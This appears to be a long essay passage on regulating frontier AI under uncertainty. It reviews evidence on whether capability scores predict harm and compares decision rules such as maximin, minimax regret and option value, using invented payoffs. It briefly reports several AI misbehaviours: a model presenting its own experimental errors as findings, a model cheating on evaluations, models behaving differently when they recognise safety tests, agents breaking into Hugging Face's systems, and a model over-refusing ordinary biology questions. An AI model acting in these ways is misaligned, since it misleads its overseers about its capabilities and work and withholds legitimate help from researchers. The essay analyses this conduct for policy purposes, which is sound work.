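Nobody can directly estimate how well a capability score predicts harm, because several steps separate the two. The score has to reflect what a model can do in real work, that ability has to be of a kind that would help someone do damage, and the damage depends on how safeguards and defenders respond. Most of the evidence is about the first step, whether scores reflect what models can do in real work.

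Some evidence supports using the scores as a surrogate. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task*, a pilot published on 30 November 2026, randomly assigned participants to one of two Anthropic models, Opus 4.6 from February or the newer Fable 5. Everyone had eight hours of active working time to make the same AI fine-tuning script run faster. Participants with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, which makes them 1.8 times as fast. Because assignment was random, the difference can't be explained by better engineers choosing the better model. But the pilot covers only one task, and one pair of models gives a single data point, which isn't enough to establish how scores relate to speed. It also measures the gain from a newer model over an older one, not the gain from having AI at all.

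Results on freelance work are similar. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports the share of real freelance projects on which judges found an AI's work at least as good as the human's. The share was 15.8% for Fable 5 and 8.3% for Opus 4.8, the next-best Anthropic model in the comparison.

Hua (2026), in *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done*, found almost no difference in accepted work between Fable 5 and Opus 4.8, which scores about 11 percentage points lower on a standard coding benchmark. The US export-control directive of June 2026 took Fable 5 away from every customer for 19 days, and most of its users moved to Opus 4.8. Hua followed 297 of them on GitHub, where programmers propose changes to shared code, with 8,908 other developers as a control group. Access to Fable 5 raised the share of proposed changes accepted within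 a week by 1.4 percentage points (interval −1.4 to +4.3). Across five ordinary model upgrades, the share changed by −0.9 points (interval −1.9 to +0.2). In both comparisons, higher benchmark scores came with little change in the share of work accepted.

However, Hua's outcome had little room to improve, because developers who upgraded were already getting 94.5% of their changes accepted. Acceptance is also a weak surrogate for the quality of the work, since in a sample from the suspension study, developers had approved their own work in 95% of the accepted changes. METR's pilot measured a program's running time, which had no such ceiling, and found a large effect. The pilot is probably the better guide for a regulator, because dangerous uses of a model are likely to strain its abilities, while routine changes to a person's own code do not.

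Hand-graded work gives a more direct reason to doubt that a high score means a model can do a job. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, gave leading models tasks from their own jobs at Epoch AI, a research organisation, and marked the results against the standards they apply to colleagues. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could hand the task over. The best models in October, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%. One of Astra's mistakes was to set the limit on models' output so low in an experiment that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a finding about the models. (The average is a little harsh, because Epoch had dropped a charting task that Fable 5.1 could usually do.)

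In November, Hong (2026) repeated the exercise with six models in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* None met the standard for employees, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the top two models on the Epoch Capabilities Index. One employer's tasks and tastes can't settle how useful these models are in general, but at Epoch even the models with the best benchmark scores didn't do acceptable work.

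The relationship between a surrogate and the outcome also varies by field. In *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026), Fable 5 was nearly indistinguishable from Sonnet 4.6, a smaller and older Anthropic model, on open-ended business cases. The paper suggests that training for software engineering doesn't necessarily improve such work. METR measures time horizons mostly on software tasks, so they could be equally uninformative about biology.

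Even within software, work that passes a test may not be good enough to use. In a March 2026 study in METR's *Notes*, project maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI-written changes that passed a benchmark's automated tests. Counts of output can also overstate what AI contributes. Anthropic reported that its staff merged eight times as much code per day as before AI, but Thomas Kwa of METR argues that this implies a much smaller gain for individual researchers, who would be more than twice as productive. For the same reason, METR (2026) asked the technical workers it surveyed in May about the value of their work separately from its speed.

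Better trials comparing work with and without AI would help, but they are becoming harder to run. METR (2026) reported in February that its trials were probably missing the most enthusiastic users, because developers who expect a lot from AI are reluctant to take part if they may have to work without it. Paying $50 an hour instead of $150 probably made this worse. If the people who gain most stay away, the measured gain will be too small.

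### From real work to the ability to do harm

Evaluators can rarely ask a model to carry out an attack, so they set it safer proxy tasks that resemble parts of one. In *Declare and Justify*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) write that this works only if a model that fails the proxy task is also unable to do the dangerous one, which means the proxy must test a skill the attack requires. They think evaluators might be able to justify this assumption for human misuse, if the evaluators understand the possible attacks as well as an attacker would. They see no clear way to justify it for a model acting on its own, which might find a route that needs none of the tested skills.

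Danger tests of this kind set a lower bound on how dangerous a model is. *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) models the estimate as the highest level of danger that any test detects. If tests are spread evenly along the scale of danger and k measures how sensitive they are, the chance of underestimating a model's danger by at least d levels is e^(−kd). The chance of being at least one level too low is therefore 37% when k = 1 and 5% when k = 3. The formula assumes that a model never passes a test above its true level. If evaluators count Sol's cheating as success, that assumption fails and the estimate is no longer a lower bound.

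The best direct evidence comes from biology. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes an eight-week randomised trial in which 153 novices did laboratory work modelled on the steps for building a virus, including cell culture, molecular cloning and virus production. Four of the 77 novices who had help from AI models completed the core sequence, as did five of the 76 who had only the internet. Models of that period did very well on written biology tests, so a regulator relying on those tests would have expected a bigger difference. So few people in either group finished that the trial can't rule out a moderate effect, and the models it used are now more than a year old. It also tested only beginners, and trained biologists might gain more or less from the same advice.

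The step from ability to harm looks much shorter in hacking, which requires no manual skill. The AI agents that broke into Hugging Face's systems during a cybersecurity evaluation demonstrated the dangerous ability itself rather than a proxy for it. But we can't tell from one incident how the chance of another rises with a model's score.

### From the ability to do harm to harm itself

Safeguards can make a capable model fairly useless to attackers, and sometimes to legitimate users too. When LatchBio, a biology software company, tested Fable 5.1, the model refused so many questions that it answered only 7 of 100 tasks on one benchmark. A regulator who looked only at the number of correct answers would have badly underrated what Fable 5.1 knows about biology. The refusals also don't establish that the public is safe, because LatchBio asked ordinary research questions and didn't try to get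 around the safeguards. Such refusals hinder honest researchers, as false alarms do.

A safeguard's performance in testing is another surrogate. A November 2026 study in METR's *Notes* covered 19 tests of models' alignment and 36 of their capabilities. Recent models were increasingly able to tell the two kinds apart, often because a scenario looked fake. A model that recognises a safety test may behave better during the test than with real users.

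Defenders can use the same model, so the harm also depends on who finds a flaw first and how quickly people install fixes. A test of the model cannot measure either factor.

Regulators have no equivalent of the plot of past trials, which would require a set of releases with records of both the rise in capability and the harm that followed. Bova and colleagues leave harm out of their model and note that thresholds based on risk would need data on downstream harm that evaluators mostly lack. Such data will accumulate slowly because the worst harms are rare, several models are on the market at once, and attackers seldom reveal which of them helped. Waiting for catastrophes of the size that OpenAI calls severe to supply the data would also mean accepting great harm.

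### An inflated score produces the opposite error

A drug's surrogate measure usually stands in for benefit. If it makes the drug look better than it is, the regulator approves something useless or, as with flecainide after a heart attack, lethal. A capability score stands in mostly for danger. A score that is too high leads the regulator to restrict a model that was safe to release, while one that is too low leads the regulator to miss a danger.

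In drug regulation, doubting a surrogate is the cautious position, because the drug stays off the market until someone produces better evidence. But people who say that AI benchmark scores don't reflect the real world are usually arguing for release. An AI regulator that adopted the drug regulator's scepticism without noticing this difference would become more permissive by accident. To interpret a low score, the regulator needs to know whether a model could score badly and still be dangerous. Hua's evidence that high-scoring models add little to ordinary work doesn't show whether this is possible.

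Drug companies and AI developers also have different incentives. *How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias?* discusses the philosopher Bennett Holman's argument that the drug industry's financial interests distorted the evidence about heart-rhythm drugs. A drug company wants the best possible surrogate results. An AI developer wants high scores to attract customers but also wants to stay below the capability thresholds that would delay a release, so the direction of any bias depends on the purpose of the test.

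The reversal is only partial. A more capable model may be more likely to be dangerous and may do more damage if it is, but it also brings more benefits, so people lose more if a regulator restricts it needlessly. A higher score strengthens the case for restriction only if the danger grows faster than the benefit.

A rough calculation suggests that a perfect score would leave most of the uncertainty about harm in place. METR's figures of 11 and 270 hours each lie about a factor of five from their midpoint on a logarithmic scale. Suppose that each of the three later steps (to real work, to the ability to do harm, and to harm itself) is uncertain by the same factor, and that the errors are independent. Independent errors on a logarithmic scale combine as the square root of the sum of their squares, so the expected harm is uncertain by a factor of 5^√4, or 25, in either direction. An exact score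 would reduce that factor to 5^√3, or about 16. Treating the steps as equally uncertain understates the uncertainty of the later ones, given how little evidence there is about them. Even with a perfect measurement of Sol's time horizon, a regulator would have had no agreed probability that Sol was dangerous.

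## Decision rules for uncertainty without agreed probabilities

A regulator without agreed probabilities should first check whether credible estimates fall on both sides of the threshold at which its action would change. If they all fall on the same side, it can act without settling which one is right.

If a rule required extra safeguards for any model with a 50% time horizon above 8 hours, all three of METR's estimates for Sol (11, 71 and 270 hours) would trigger it, so the 24-fold difference between the lowest and the highest wouldn't affect the decision. If the threshold were 40 hours, the rule would cover Sol under the two higher estimates but not the lowest.

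Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, recommends a similar check on costs and benefits, which he calls breakeven analysis. In one of his examples, a cybersecurity regulation costs $100 million and brings benefits of between $150 million and $5 billion. Nobody can say where in that range the benefits will fall, but the regulation is worth having because even the lowest figure exceeds the cost. By the same reasoning, it would be a mistake to ban a technology with costs of $500 million and benefits of at least $600 million.

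The result depends on which estimates count as credible. METR's published intervals for Sol run from 5 to 11,400 hours and include almost any threshold a regulator might choose. The projection from the long-term trend, roughly 12 to 144 hours, includes fewer. Anyone can prolong a dispute by widening the range, so it would help to settle in advance what evidence can extend it. The range must also be for the quantity that the regulator's action depends on. If that quantity is harm rather than hours, the range is wider and will include the threshold more often.

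In another of Sunstein's examples, breakeven analysis fails because costs and benefits could each be anything from zero to $900 billion. Cost-benefit analysis has been central to US rulemaking since 1981, but Legal Planet's *Cost-Benefit Analysis and Deep Uncertainty* (2022) describes unquantifiable probabilities as its blind spot and finds no consensus in decision science on how to handle uncertain catastrophes. Several competing rules exist, and they can lead to different actions on the same facts.

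### An invented set of payoffs

The payoffs in this table are invented. Positive numbers are net benefits to society and negative numbers are net losses, in arbitrary units.

| Response | Capability is low | Capability is middle | Capability is high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continued evaluation | 10 | 4 | −60 |
| Conditional licence | 8 | 5 | −25 |
| Access restriction | 4 | 3 | −5 |
| Delayed release | −2 | −1 | 0 |

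General release with continued evaluation brings the most benefit if the model is weak and the greatest loss if it is strong. A conditional licence gives up a little of that benefit and avoids more than half of the loss. Access restriction keeps the loss small but deprives most people of the model. Delay prevents the harm entirely but causes a modest loss if the model turns out to be harmless.

The figures for high capability are averages, because even a very capable model may do no damage if its safeguards hold. The table also treats the choice as final, so it leaves out the value of information, which is what the regulator could gain by learning more before deciding.

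### Expected value

To find an option's expected value, the regulator multiplies each payoff by the probability of that state and adds the results:

E(a) = Σ p(s) u(a, s)

Here a is the option, s is the state (low, middle or high capability) and u is the payoff. Savage (1972) gave the classic argument for this rule in *Foundations of Statistics*, proving that anyone whose preferences meet certain consistency conditions acts as if they were maximising such a sum, with probabilities that express their personal degrees of belief.

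Suppose the regulator assigns probabilities of 80%, 15% and 5% to the low, middle and high capability states. The conditional licence then has the highest expected value, at 5.9, followed by continued evaluation at 5.6, restriction at 3.4 and delay at −1.75. If the probabilities are instead 90%, 8% and 2%, continued evaluation has the highest expected value, at 8.1, compared with 7.1 for the licence. Moving ten percentage points from the middle and high states to the low state therefore changes the preferred option.

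Leaving out the middle state makes it easier to see where the choice changes. If p is the probability that capability is high, continued evaluation is worth 10 − 70p and the licence is worth 8 − 33p. The two are equal when p is 2/37, or about 5.4%. The same kind of calculation gives the other boundaries.

| Probability that capability is high | Option with the highest expected value |
|---|---|
| Below about 5% | Continued evaluation |
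| About 5% to 17% | Conditional licence |
| About 17% to 55% | Access restriction |
| Above about 55% | Delayed release |

The main objection to expected value is that it requires agreed probabilities, and there are none. Nobody can say whether 2% or 8% is the better figure for Sol, yet the regulator's decision depends on which one it uses.

*Catastrophic Risk, Uncertainty, and Agency Analysis* (Phillips-Robins, 2022) argues in response that policymakers can't avoid probabilities. A person can decline a bet on a strange event, but a government has to choose some policy, even if that policy is to do nothing, and its choice implies a judgement about the odds. In the two-state version of the table, a regulator that restricts access acts as if the chance of high capability were between 17% and 55%. Phillips-Robins concludes that deep uncertainty is incoherent as an idea in practical policymaking,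 and that policymakers who have poor probability estimates should improve them.

Sunstein answers that one can also infer probabilities from the behaviour of his two Labradors, and that this doesn't mean the dogs never face real uncertainty. He is right that a probability inferred from behaviour isn't evidence about the world, but it is still useful for checking a decision. If an official restricts a model while putting the chance of high capability at 2%, the official either has different payoffs in mind from those in the calculation or is making a mistake, and the calculation gives others a reason to ask which.

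One way to avoid choosing probabilities is to treat every state as equally likely. In the three-state table, this rule favours access restriction. But Sunstein calls the rule arbitrary, and its result depends on how the analyst divides the states. If the analyst splits low capability into five narrower bands with the same payoffs, only one of the seven equally likely states is dangerous, and the rule favours the conditional licence instead.

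Expected value also becomes unreliable when rare disasters dominate the average. Phillips-Robins gives the example of climate models that all show a 5% chance of more than five degrees of warming. Warming of much more than six degrees is very unlikely under a normal distribution, but under a "fat-tailed" one, in which extreme results are more common, the chance of more than ten degrees can exceed 1%. A regulator that accepts expected-value calculations without question may also let a tiny, speculative chance of extinction outweigh everything else. Phillips-Robins therefore wants agencies to begin with the numbers and then give a plausible argument in words for any policy that relies on very small probabilities of enormous losses.

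### Maximin

Maximin requires no probabilities. The regulator chooses the option whose worst payoff is highest. The worst payoffs in the table are −60 for continued evaluation, −25 for the licence, −5 for restriction and −2 for delay, so the regulator delays release.

The rule comes from the statistician Abraham Wald, who expressed it in terms of losses and called it minimax. In his 1950 book, he described the minimax solution as generally reasonable when a probability distribution over the states "does not exist or is unknown to the experimenter" (quoted in Gilboa and Schmeidler, *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, 1986).

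Maximin bases the choice on the worst case, however unlikely it is. With these payoffs, the regulator would delay release even if the chance of high capability were one in a million. Phillips-Robins describes a heart drug that trials have found safe and that would probably save thousands of lives. Experts see a 0.001% chance that the trials missed a serious long-term problem. A regulator following maximin would have to reject the drug, and by the same reasoning could approve hardly any drugs.

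Defenders of maximin can reply that both examples include a probability, while the rule is meant for cases where nobody has one. Sunstein makes this reply to economists who claim that maximin assumes infinite risk aversion. But he also accepts that regulators are rarely in complete ignorance and can often say at least that a risk lies between, for example, 1% and 5%. When they can give such a range, the objection to maximin still largely applies.

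### When precaution makes sense

Maximin is one version of the precautionary principle, which says that governments should act against extreme threats even when nobody knows how probable they are. Sunstein, in *The Paralyzing Principle*, objects that a regulator who applied the principle consistently could not choose any option, because every option carries risks. Restricting Sol might stop an attacker, but it might also keep defenders from finding and fixing security flaws.

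Supporters have tried to narrow the principle to avoid this. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner, whose argument Sunstein discusses, would apply it only when three conditions from John Rawls's theory of justice hold: nobody can assign reliable probabilities, the people choosing care little about gains beyond what maximin guarantees, and the other options have outcomes they could hardly accept. Gardiner adds that the threat must be realistic.

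The condition about gains causes the most trouble. A government that gives up almost nothing by avoiding a possible catastrophe should avoid it, and needs no special rule to decide that. Disputes arise because precaution means giving up a lot. Sunstein points out that eliminating the worst cases associated with AI would mean losing extraordinary gains in money, health and safety. He imagines a society that faces many possible catastrophes of unknown probability and other serious hazards of known probability. If it spends whatever it takes to remove the possible catastrophes, it may have nothing left to address an extremely bad hazard that has a 90% chance of happening.

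The maximin rule is to choose the option with the least bad worst case. Sunstein's *Maximin* (2020) calls it a terrible idea for regulation in general, though attractive under certain conditions. In a 2024 essay, he asks how much worse the worst case is than the other bad outcomes, and what the regulator would lose by avoiding it. Officials can often answer both questions roughly without probabilities. He thinks maximin makes most sense when one option's worst case is far worse than the other's, the possible gains don't differ hugely, and following the rule doesn't cause very large losses.

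With the invented payoffs, these conditions favour restriction over continued evaluation. Restricting access improves the outcome by 55 if capability is high, but worsens it by 6 if capability is low and by 1 if it is middling. Delaying release as well improves the outcome by only another 5 if capability is high, and worsens it by another 6 if capability is low and 4 if it is middling. Strict maximin would still require the delay, though Sunstein's version gives no good reason for it.

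Phillips-Robins criticised the idea of a plausibility threshold two years before Sunstein's essay. The criticism is that a regulator has to estimate a threat's probability to decide whether it is realistic enough to count, and might as well use that estimate in a cost-benefit analysis. This is a fair point, but judging that a risk is more than negligible takes much less information than judging whether it is nearer 5% or 17%.

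A more damaging criticism of maximin is that every available policy may leave the worst case possible. No pandemic plan rules out a disastrous pandemic, so maximin can't help a government choose among plans. The averages in the table hide this problem. If someone could steal a model during a delay and cause the same catastrophe that might follow a general release, delay and release would have equally bad worst cases. To choose between them, the regulator would have to judge how much each one reduced the probability of catastrophe.

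Tokson favours maximin for AI but also argues that experts can estimate the risk of extinction by estimating the chance of each step towards it and multiplying the results. These positions are in some tension, because better estimates weaken the reason for ignoring them and looking only at the worst case.

Sunstein doesn't think decision theory can resolve the hardest cases. He considers strong protective measures reasonable when the probability of catastrophe is unknown and waiting to learn more would be imprudent, even if some of the measures prove unnecessary.

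### Minimax regret

Savage rejected Wald's maximin rule because it can make evidence useless. He imagines a person who suspects that a ladder is defective. Replacing the ladder has a payoff of −1, while using it has a payoff of 1 if it is sound and −10 if it is defective. Under maximin, the person replaces the ladder no matter how strongly an imperfect test suggests that it is sound, because relying on the test could only lower the worst expected payoff.

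Savage's alternative compares each payoff with the best that anyone could have achieved in the same state. He called the difference a loss, because he thought "regret" too emotional a word, but regret is now the usual name:

regret(a, s) = max u(a′, s) − u(a, s)

The maximum is over all available options a′. The minimax regret rule is to choose the option whose largest regret is smallest. Throwing away a sound ladder has a regret of 2. If a test is wrong one time in ten, relying on it has an average regret of 0.9 when the ladder is defective and 0.2 when it is sound. The person therefore relies on the test, because 0.9 is less than 2.

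The regrets for the four responses are as follows.

| Response | Low | Middle | High | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continued evaluation | 0 | 1 | 60 | 60 |
| Conditional licence | 2 | 0 | 25 | 25 |
| Access restriction | 6 | 2 | 5 | 6 |
| Delayed release | 12 | 6 | 0 | 12 |

A regulator following minimax regret restricts access. Delay does worse because the rule counts lost benefits as well as harm.

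Savage thought the minimax regret rule most acceptable when the largest regret it allows is small compared with what could happen under the alternatives. That holds here, since the largest possible regret is 6 for restriction and 25 and 60 for the other options. He also suggested the rule as a compromise for groups such as juries, whose members share values but disagree about probabilities. Restriction can't turn out more than 6 worse than the best option, whatever probabilities an official believes in. The argument for compromise is weaker for AI because people also disagree about values.

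The standard objection to minimax regret is that the choice can depend on an option the regulator rejects. Suppose someone adds a fifth response, releasing the model's weights for anyone to download, with payoffs of 30, 10 and −100. Its largest regret is 100, so the regulator won't choose it. But its high payoff in the low state raises the largest regret of restriction from 6 to 26, while the licence's stays at 25. The regulator now prefers the licence to restriction, although the payoffs of both are unchanged.

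In a 1951 review of Wald's book, Savage replied that a new option can reasonably change a group's compromise, because some members may have wanted that option. His reply is less convincing when an interested party writes the list of options. A developer could make restriction look worse by proposing an extravagant alternative, so a regulator using this rule should decide which options are open to it before anyone lobbies over the result.

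Minimax regret can also leave out information that people have. Savage gives the example of an even-money bet, made in the 1950s, that internal combustion engines in American cars would be obsolete by 1970. Under the rule, a person should toss a coin to decide whether to take the bet, though almost anyone would have thought it a bad one. He later described the minimax theory of statistics as an acknowledged failure. The rule is still used for narrower purposes, including in the economist Charles Manski's work on drug approval.

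### Hurwicz's rule

Maximin considers only the worst that could happen. In 1951 the economist Leonid Hurwicz proposed giving some weight to the best outcome too, as M-Phi's *Hurwicz's Criterion of Realism and decision-making under massive uncertainty* (2020) recounts. The score of an option is

H(a) = α × (best payoff of a) + (1 − α) × (worst payoff of a)

where α is a number between 0 and 1 that expresses optimism. Setting it to 0 gives maximin. On the invented payoffs, the regulator delays release if α is below about 0.43, restricts access between there and 0.83, grants a licence up to about 0.95, and allows general release only above that. Even a regulator that gave the best case four times the weight of the worst would restrict access.

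Under this rule, payoffs between the extremes don't affect an option's score. If the licence's payoff in the middle state fell from 5 to −20, the licence's score wouldn't change, even though it would be a much less attractive option.

Without probabilities, it is hard to avoid judging options only by their best and worst cases. Hurwicz proved that this follows from some conditions that seem reasonable. One is that it shouldn't matter which state brings which payoff. Another is that merging two states should change nothing if each option pays the same in both. The conditions imply that payoffs of 0, 0 and 10 in three states are as good as payoffs of 0, 10 and 10. Yet the second set is never worse and is better in one state, so most people would prefer it. M-Phi notes that adding this preference to the conditions makes them inconsistent.

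A reader of the post concluded that anyone who refuses to assign probabilities has no principled way to weigh the middle cases. The value of α has no basis in evidence either, but a legislature could set it in advance, so that an agency didn't become more or less cautious depending on which company had applied.

### Maxmin expected utility

Gilboa and Schmeidler allow a decision-maker to use a set of probability distributions instead of one. The decision-maker works out an option's expected value under each distribution in the set and takes the lowest:

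J(a) = min E(a), over all distributions P in the set C

Under this rule, the best option is the one with the highest minimum expected value across a set C of probability distributions. The rule is the same as ordinary expected value if C contains a single distribution, and the same as maximin if C contains every possible distribution.

The rule of ranking options by their lowest expected value was developed to explain the preference Ellsberg found for bets with known odds. Suppose one urn holds 50 black and 50 red balls, another holds 100 black and red balls in unknown proportions, and someone thinks the second could be anywhere from 40% to 60% black. A bet that pays $100 if a chosen colour is drawn then has a lowest expected value of $40 with the second urn, compared with $50 with the first.

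Gilboa and Schmeidler proved that a person follows this rule if their preferences satisfy a few conditions, most of which are standard. The first distinctive condition is that someone who is indifferent between two uncertain options likes a mixture of them at least as much as either one, because the mixture works as a hedge. The second is that mixing each of two options with the same guaranteed outcome never reverses the preference between them.

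One adviser might give the earlier probabilities of 80%, 15% and 5%, and another might give 90%, 8% and 2%. Across the two, the lowest expected value is 5.6 for continued evaluation and 5.9 for the licence, so the regulator grants the licence. If a third adviser gives 60%, 20% and 20%, the lowest value drops to 0.8 for the licence and 2.0 for restriction, and this one pessimistic estimate leads the regulator to restrict access instead.

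The main dispute is therefore over whose probabilities belong in the set. Defenders can say that a regulator should include only distributions that the evidence doesn't rule out, which makes the rule much less extreme than maximin. Anyone who wants to exclude the third adviser would then have to show what is wrong with a probability of 20%, and METR's conflicting estimates would make this difficult.

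A regulator can also use a set of distributions to find what people agree on. *Objective and Subjective Rationality* calls choosing one option over another "objectively rational" if the chosen option's expected value is at least as high as the other's under every distribution in the set. With only the first two advisers, this test does not rank continued evaluation against the licence. But both options have a higher expected value than restriction or delay under either adviser's probabilities, so the regulator could drop those two without deciding which adviser to believe.

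### Info-gap

Yakov Ben-Haim's info-gap theory, which grew out of work on the reliability of mechanical structures, reverses the usual order. The decision-maker first sets an acceptable result and then asks how wrong the data and models could be before an option failed to deliver it, according to Technion's *Info-gap Theory of Decision*. Moshe Sniedovich's *Reviews of publications on Info-Gap decision theory* (2011), which is critical of the theory, gives a formal definition that one can write as

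robustness(a) = the largest ε such that r(a, u) ≥ r* for every u within ε of û

where û is the best estimate of the unknown quantity, u is its true value, r is the result and r* is the lowest acceptable result. The decision-maker chooses the most robust option.

This example uses only the low and high states from the table, with a best estimate of 2% for the chance of high capability. If the regulator requires an expected payoff of at least 3, continued evaluation meets the requirement until the true chance reaches 10%, restriction until 11% and the licence until 15%, so the licence is the most robust. If the regulator requires only that the expected payoff not be negative, restriction is the most robust, since it meets that requirement up to 44%. If the regulator requires at least 7, continued evaluation is the most robust. The rule doesn't need agreed probabilities for the states, but its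 answer depends heavily on what payoff the regulator considers good enough.

Sniedovich objects that info-gap theory can find only decisions that withstand small departures from the starting estimate. Suppose a regulator starts from an estimate of 11 hours for Sol's time horizon. An option that works well for horizons up to 40 hours and fails beyond that could score better than one that does poorly at 35 hours but well at 270. It is odd to judge every option by how it performs near an estimate that is in doubt.

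Sniedovich also argues that info-gap is mathematically a form of maximin. Ben-Haim, in a passage Sniedovich quotes, answers that his method differs because it lets people choose a policy "without ever specifying how wrong the model actually is". That is convenient, but a regulator with three estimates as far apart as Sol's already knows the error could be large and has little reason to start from any one of them.

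### Agreeing on a band

All of these rules still require judgement, but the bands in the expected-value table reduce how much the parties have to agree on. Suppose a developer puts the chance of high capability at 6%, an outside evaluator at 10% and a government agency at 16%. Even if they use different methods and never settle on one figure, they would all choose the conditional licence on these payoffs. As in the straddling test for hours, they only need to agree on whether the chance lies within a range, here between about one in 18 and one in six, which is easier than agreeing on the chance itself.

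Disagreement near a boundary also does little harm. At 6%, the licence is worth 6.0 and continued evaluation 5.8, so the wrong choice loses only 0.2. But at 30%, continued evaluation is worth −11 and restriction 1.3, a difference of 12.3. The parties can therefore focus on disagreements that cross a whole band.

Decision rules that don't need agreed probabilities still require rough agreement on the payoffs, and for AI this may be the harder part. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell et al., 2025) argues that nobody can yet list the catastrophes that frontier AI might cause, let alone give them probabilities. With a new drug, by contrast, regulators worry about liver damage or cancer, whose effects doctors already understand. The paper proposes that one group write detailed scenarios of possible AI disasters and that insurance underwriters independently estimate how likely and how costly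 each would be. The US government already asks insurers to do part of this for terrorism, for instance by estimating their losses from an imagined radioactive bomb in Atlanta.

Such work could move the bands as well as the probabilities. If new scenarios doubled every loss in the high-capability column, the boundaries would fall from about 5%, 17% and 55% to about 3%, 9% and 38%. Parties who agreed on a probability of 10% would then have to restrict access instead of granting a licence.

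## Waiting for better evidence

The payoff table treated the regulator's choice as final, but a regulator can often put off part of a decision, for example by keeping Sol in a limited preview while METR builds longer tasks. The case for waiting depends on what the regulator expects to learn, how long that will take and which choices will still be open afterwards.

### Option value

Economists worked out the basic argument for waiting in the 1970s, in studies of land and wildlife. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, made it at about the same time as the French economist Claude Henry. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, gives a simple version. Someone has to decide whether to develop a piece of land. Development is permanent, but an owner who preserves the land this year can still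 develop it next year, and by then will know more about what each use is worth. The value of keeping the choice open is

E[max(D, P)] − max(E[D], E[P])

where D and P are next year's benefits from development and from preservation. The first term is what the owner can expect by choosing after the news arrives, and the second is what the owner can expect by choosing now on the averages. The first is never smaller, because an owner who learns something can always ignore it.

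Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck applied the same reasoning to business investment. Pindyck's *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment* (1990) gives the example of a factory that costs $800 and makes one widget a year forever. A widget sells for $100 now, but from next year the price will be either $150 or $50, with equal chances. At 10% interest, building the factory today is worth $300 on average. Waiting a year and building only if the price rises is worth $386, even though the firm gives up a year's sales, so being able to wait is worth $86. If the factory cost less than $642, the firm should build it at once, because the lost sales would outweigh the chance of avoiding a mistake.

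Bernanke (1980), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment*, gives the general rule that a decision-maker should commit only when deferring would lose more than the information gained by waiting is expected to be worth. Fisher adds that waiting has value only if the decision-maker learns something and remains free to act on it. A regulator can easily lack that freedom. According to *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), a study of how firms adopt AI, a later decision counts as an option only if the holder has a credible right to make it. The US government's control over Sol's release depended on OpenAI's consent, so it was unclear whether the government had such a right.

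### Both choices can be hard to reverse

Option value favours whichever choice keeps more possibilities open, though it is often taken as an argument for caution. Pindyck (1998), in *Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy*, shows that environmental policy involves two opposing kinds of irreversibility. Pollution can do lasting damage, which is a reason to act early, but a power station that has installed expensive filters can't get its money back if the pollution turns out to be harmless, which is a reason to wait.

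Nobody can recall a frontier model's weights once people have downloaded them, but a government can cut off access to a model that runs on the developer's own computers, as happened with Fable 5.

Withholding a model causes permanent harm too, such as attacks through flaws that defenders would have used the model to fix. A developer may also lose its lead, and Pindyck's firm has less reason to wait when a competitor is about to enter a market with room for only one firm. Similarly, Winter and Bullock (2026) argue in *Radical Optionality* that if democracies restrict AI research, authoritarian states will almost certainly continue it.

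Rules can also be hard to reverse. Winter and Bullock give the example of SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that covered only models costing more than $100 million to train. The governor vetoed it. Within months, the Chinese company DeepSeek had built a leading model from a base model whose final training run apparently cost less than $6 million. If the bill had become law, the legislature would have had to pass another bill to change the $100 million threshold.

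The months lost to waiting cannot be recovered, but their number is limited, while the damage from a dangerous release may not be limited. This difference favours some caution, though how much depends on what the regulator could learn by waiting.

### What an answer would be worth

With probabilities of 80%, 15% and 5% for low, middle and high capability, the best choice in the payoff table was the conditional licence, worth 5.9 units. Suppose the regulator could learn the true state before choosing. It would then allow general release if capability were low, grant the licence if it were middling and delay release if it were high. On average it could expect

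0.8 × 10 + 0.15 × 5 + 0.05 × 0 = 8.75

so the answer is worth 8.75 − 5.9 = 2.85 units. This has the same form as Fisher's expression. A wait that settles the question is worthwhile only if it costs less than 2.85.

More than half of that value, 1.6 units, comes from the chance of finding that the model is weak and releasing it without conditions, and only 1.25 units come from avoiding harm. So a regulator that investigates but never loosens its rules in response would lose most of the value of investigating.

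A real test is worth less than a perfect one because it can be wrong. Suppose a test reports only whether capability is high, and is wrong one time in ten whether capability is high or not. An alarm would raise the probability of high capability from 5% to 32%, and the regulator would restrict access. An all-clear would lower it to about 0.6%, and the regulator would allow general release. This test is worth about 1.7 units. A test that is wrong three times in ten is worth about 0.5, and one that is wrong almost half the time is worth nothing, because the regulator would grant the licence whatever the result. Even a perfect measurement of Sol's time horizon would be an imperfect test of danger.

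The loss from waiting depends on what the regulator allows in the meantime. The next table shows expected payoffs on the same invented scale. It assumes that a model is useful for 12 months, that its benefits arrive evenly over that time, and that a study ends with a perfect answer. It also assumes that if capability is high, the harm is immediate and irreversible.

| Length of study | Delayed release during the study | Access restriction during the study | Conditional licence during the study |
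|---|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 8.5 | 8.4 | 7.5 |
| 1 month | 7.9 | 8.1 | 7.4 |
| 3 months | 6.1 | 7.2 | 7.1 |
| 6 months | 3.5 | 6.0 | 6.7 |

Withholding the model entirely is best only if the study will take no more than about two and a half weeks. Restricting access is best for studies that take longer than that, up to about three and a half months. For longer studies, it is best to grant the licence and study the model in use. Withholding the model entirely for more than about three months is worse than granting the licence and never studying the model. Different payoffs would change these thresholds, but the longer the study takes, the more benefit is lost by withholding the model.

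### The range in months of progress

Twelve months may be a generous estimate of how long a frontier model stays at the frontier. If time horizons double every 3.6 months, one can convert any ratio between two estimates into time:

months = 3.6 × log₂(ratio)

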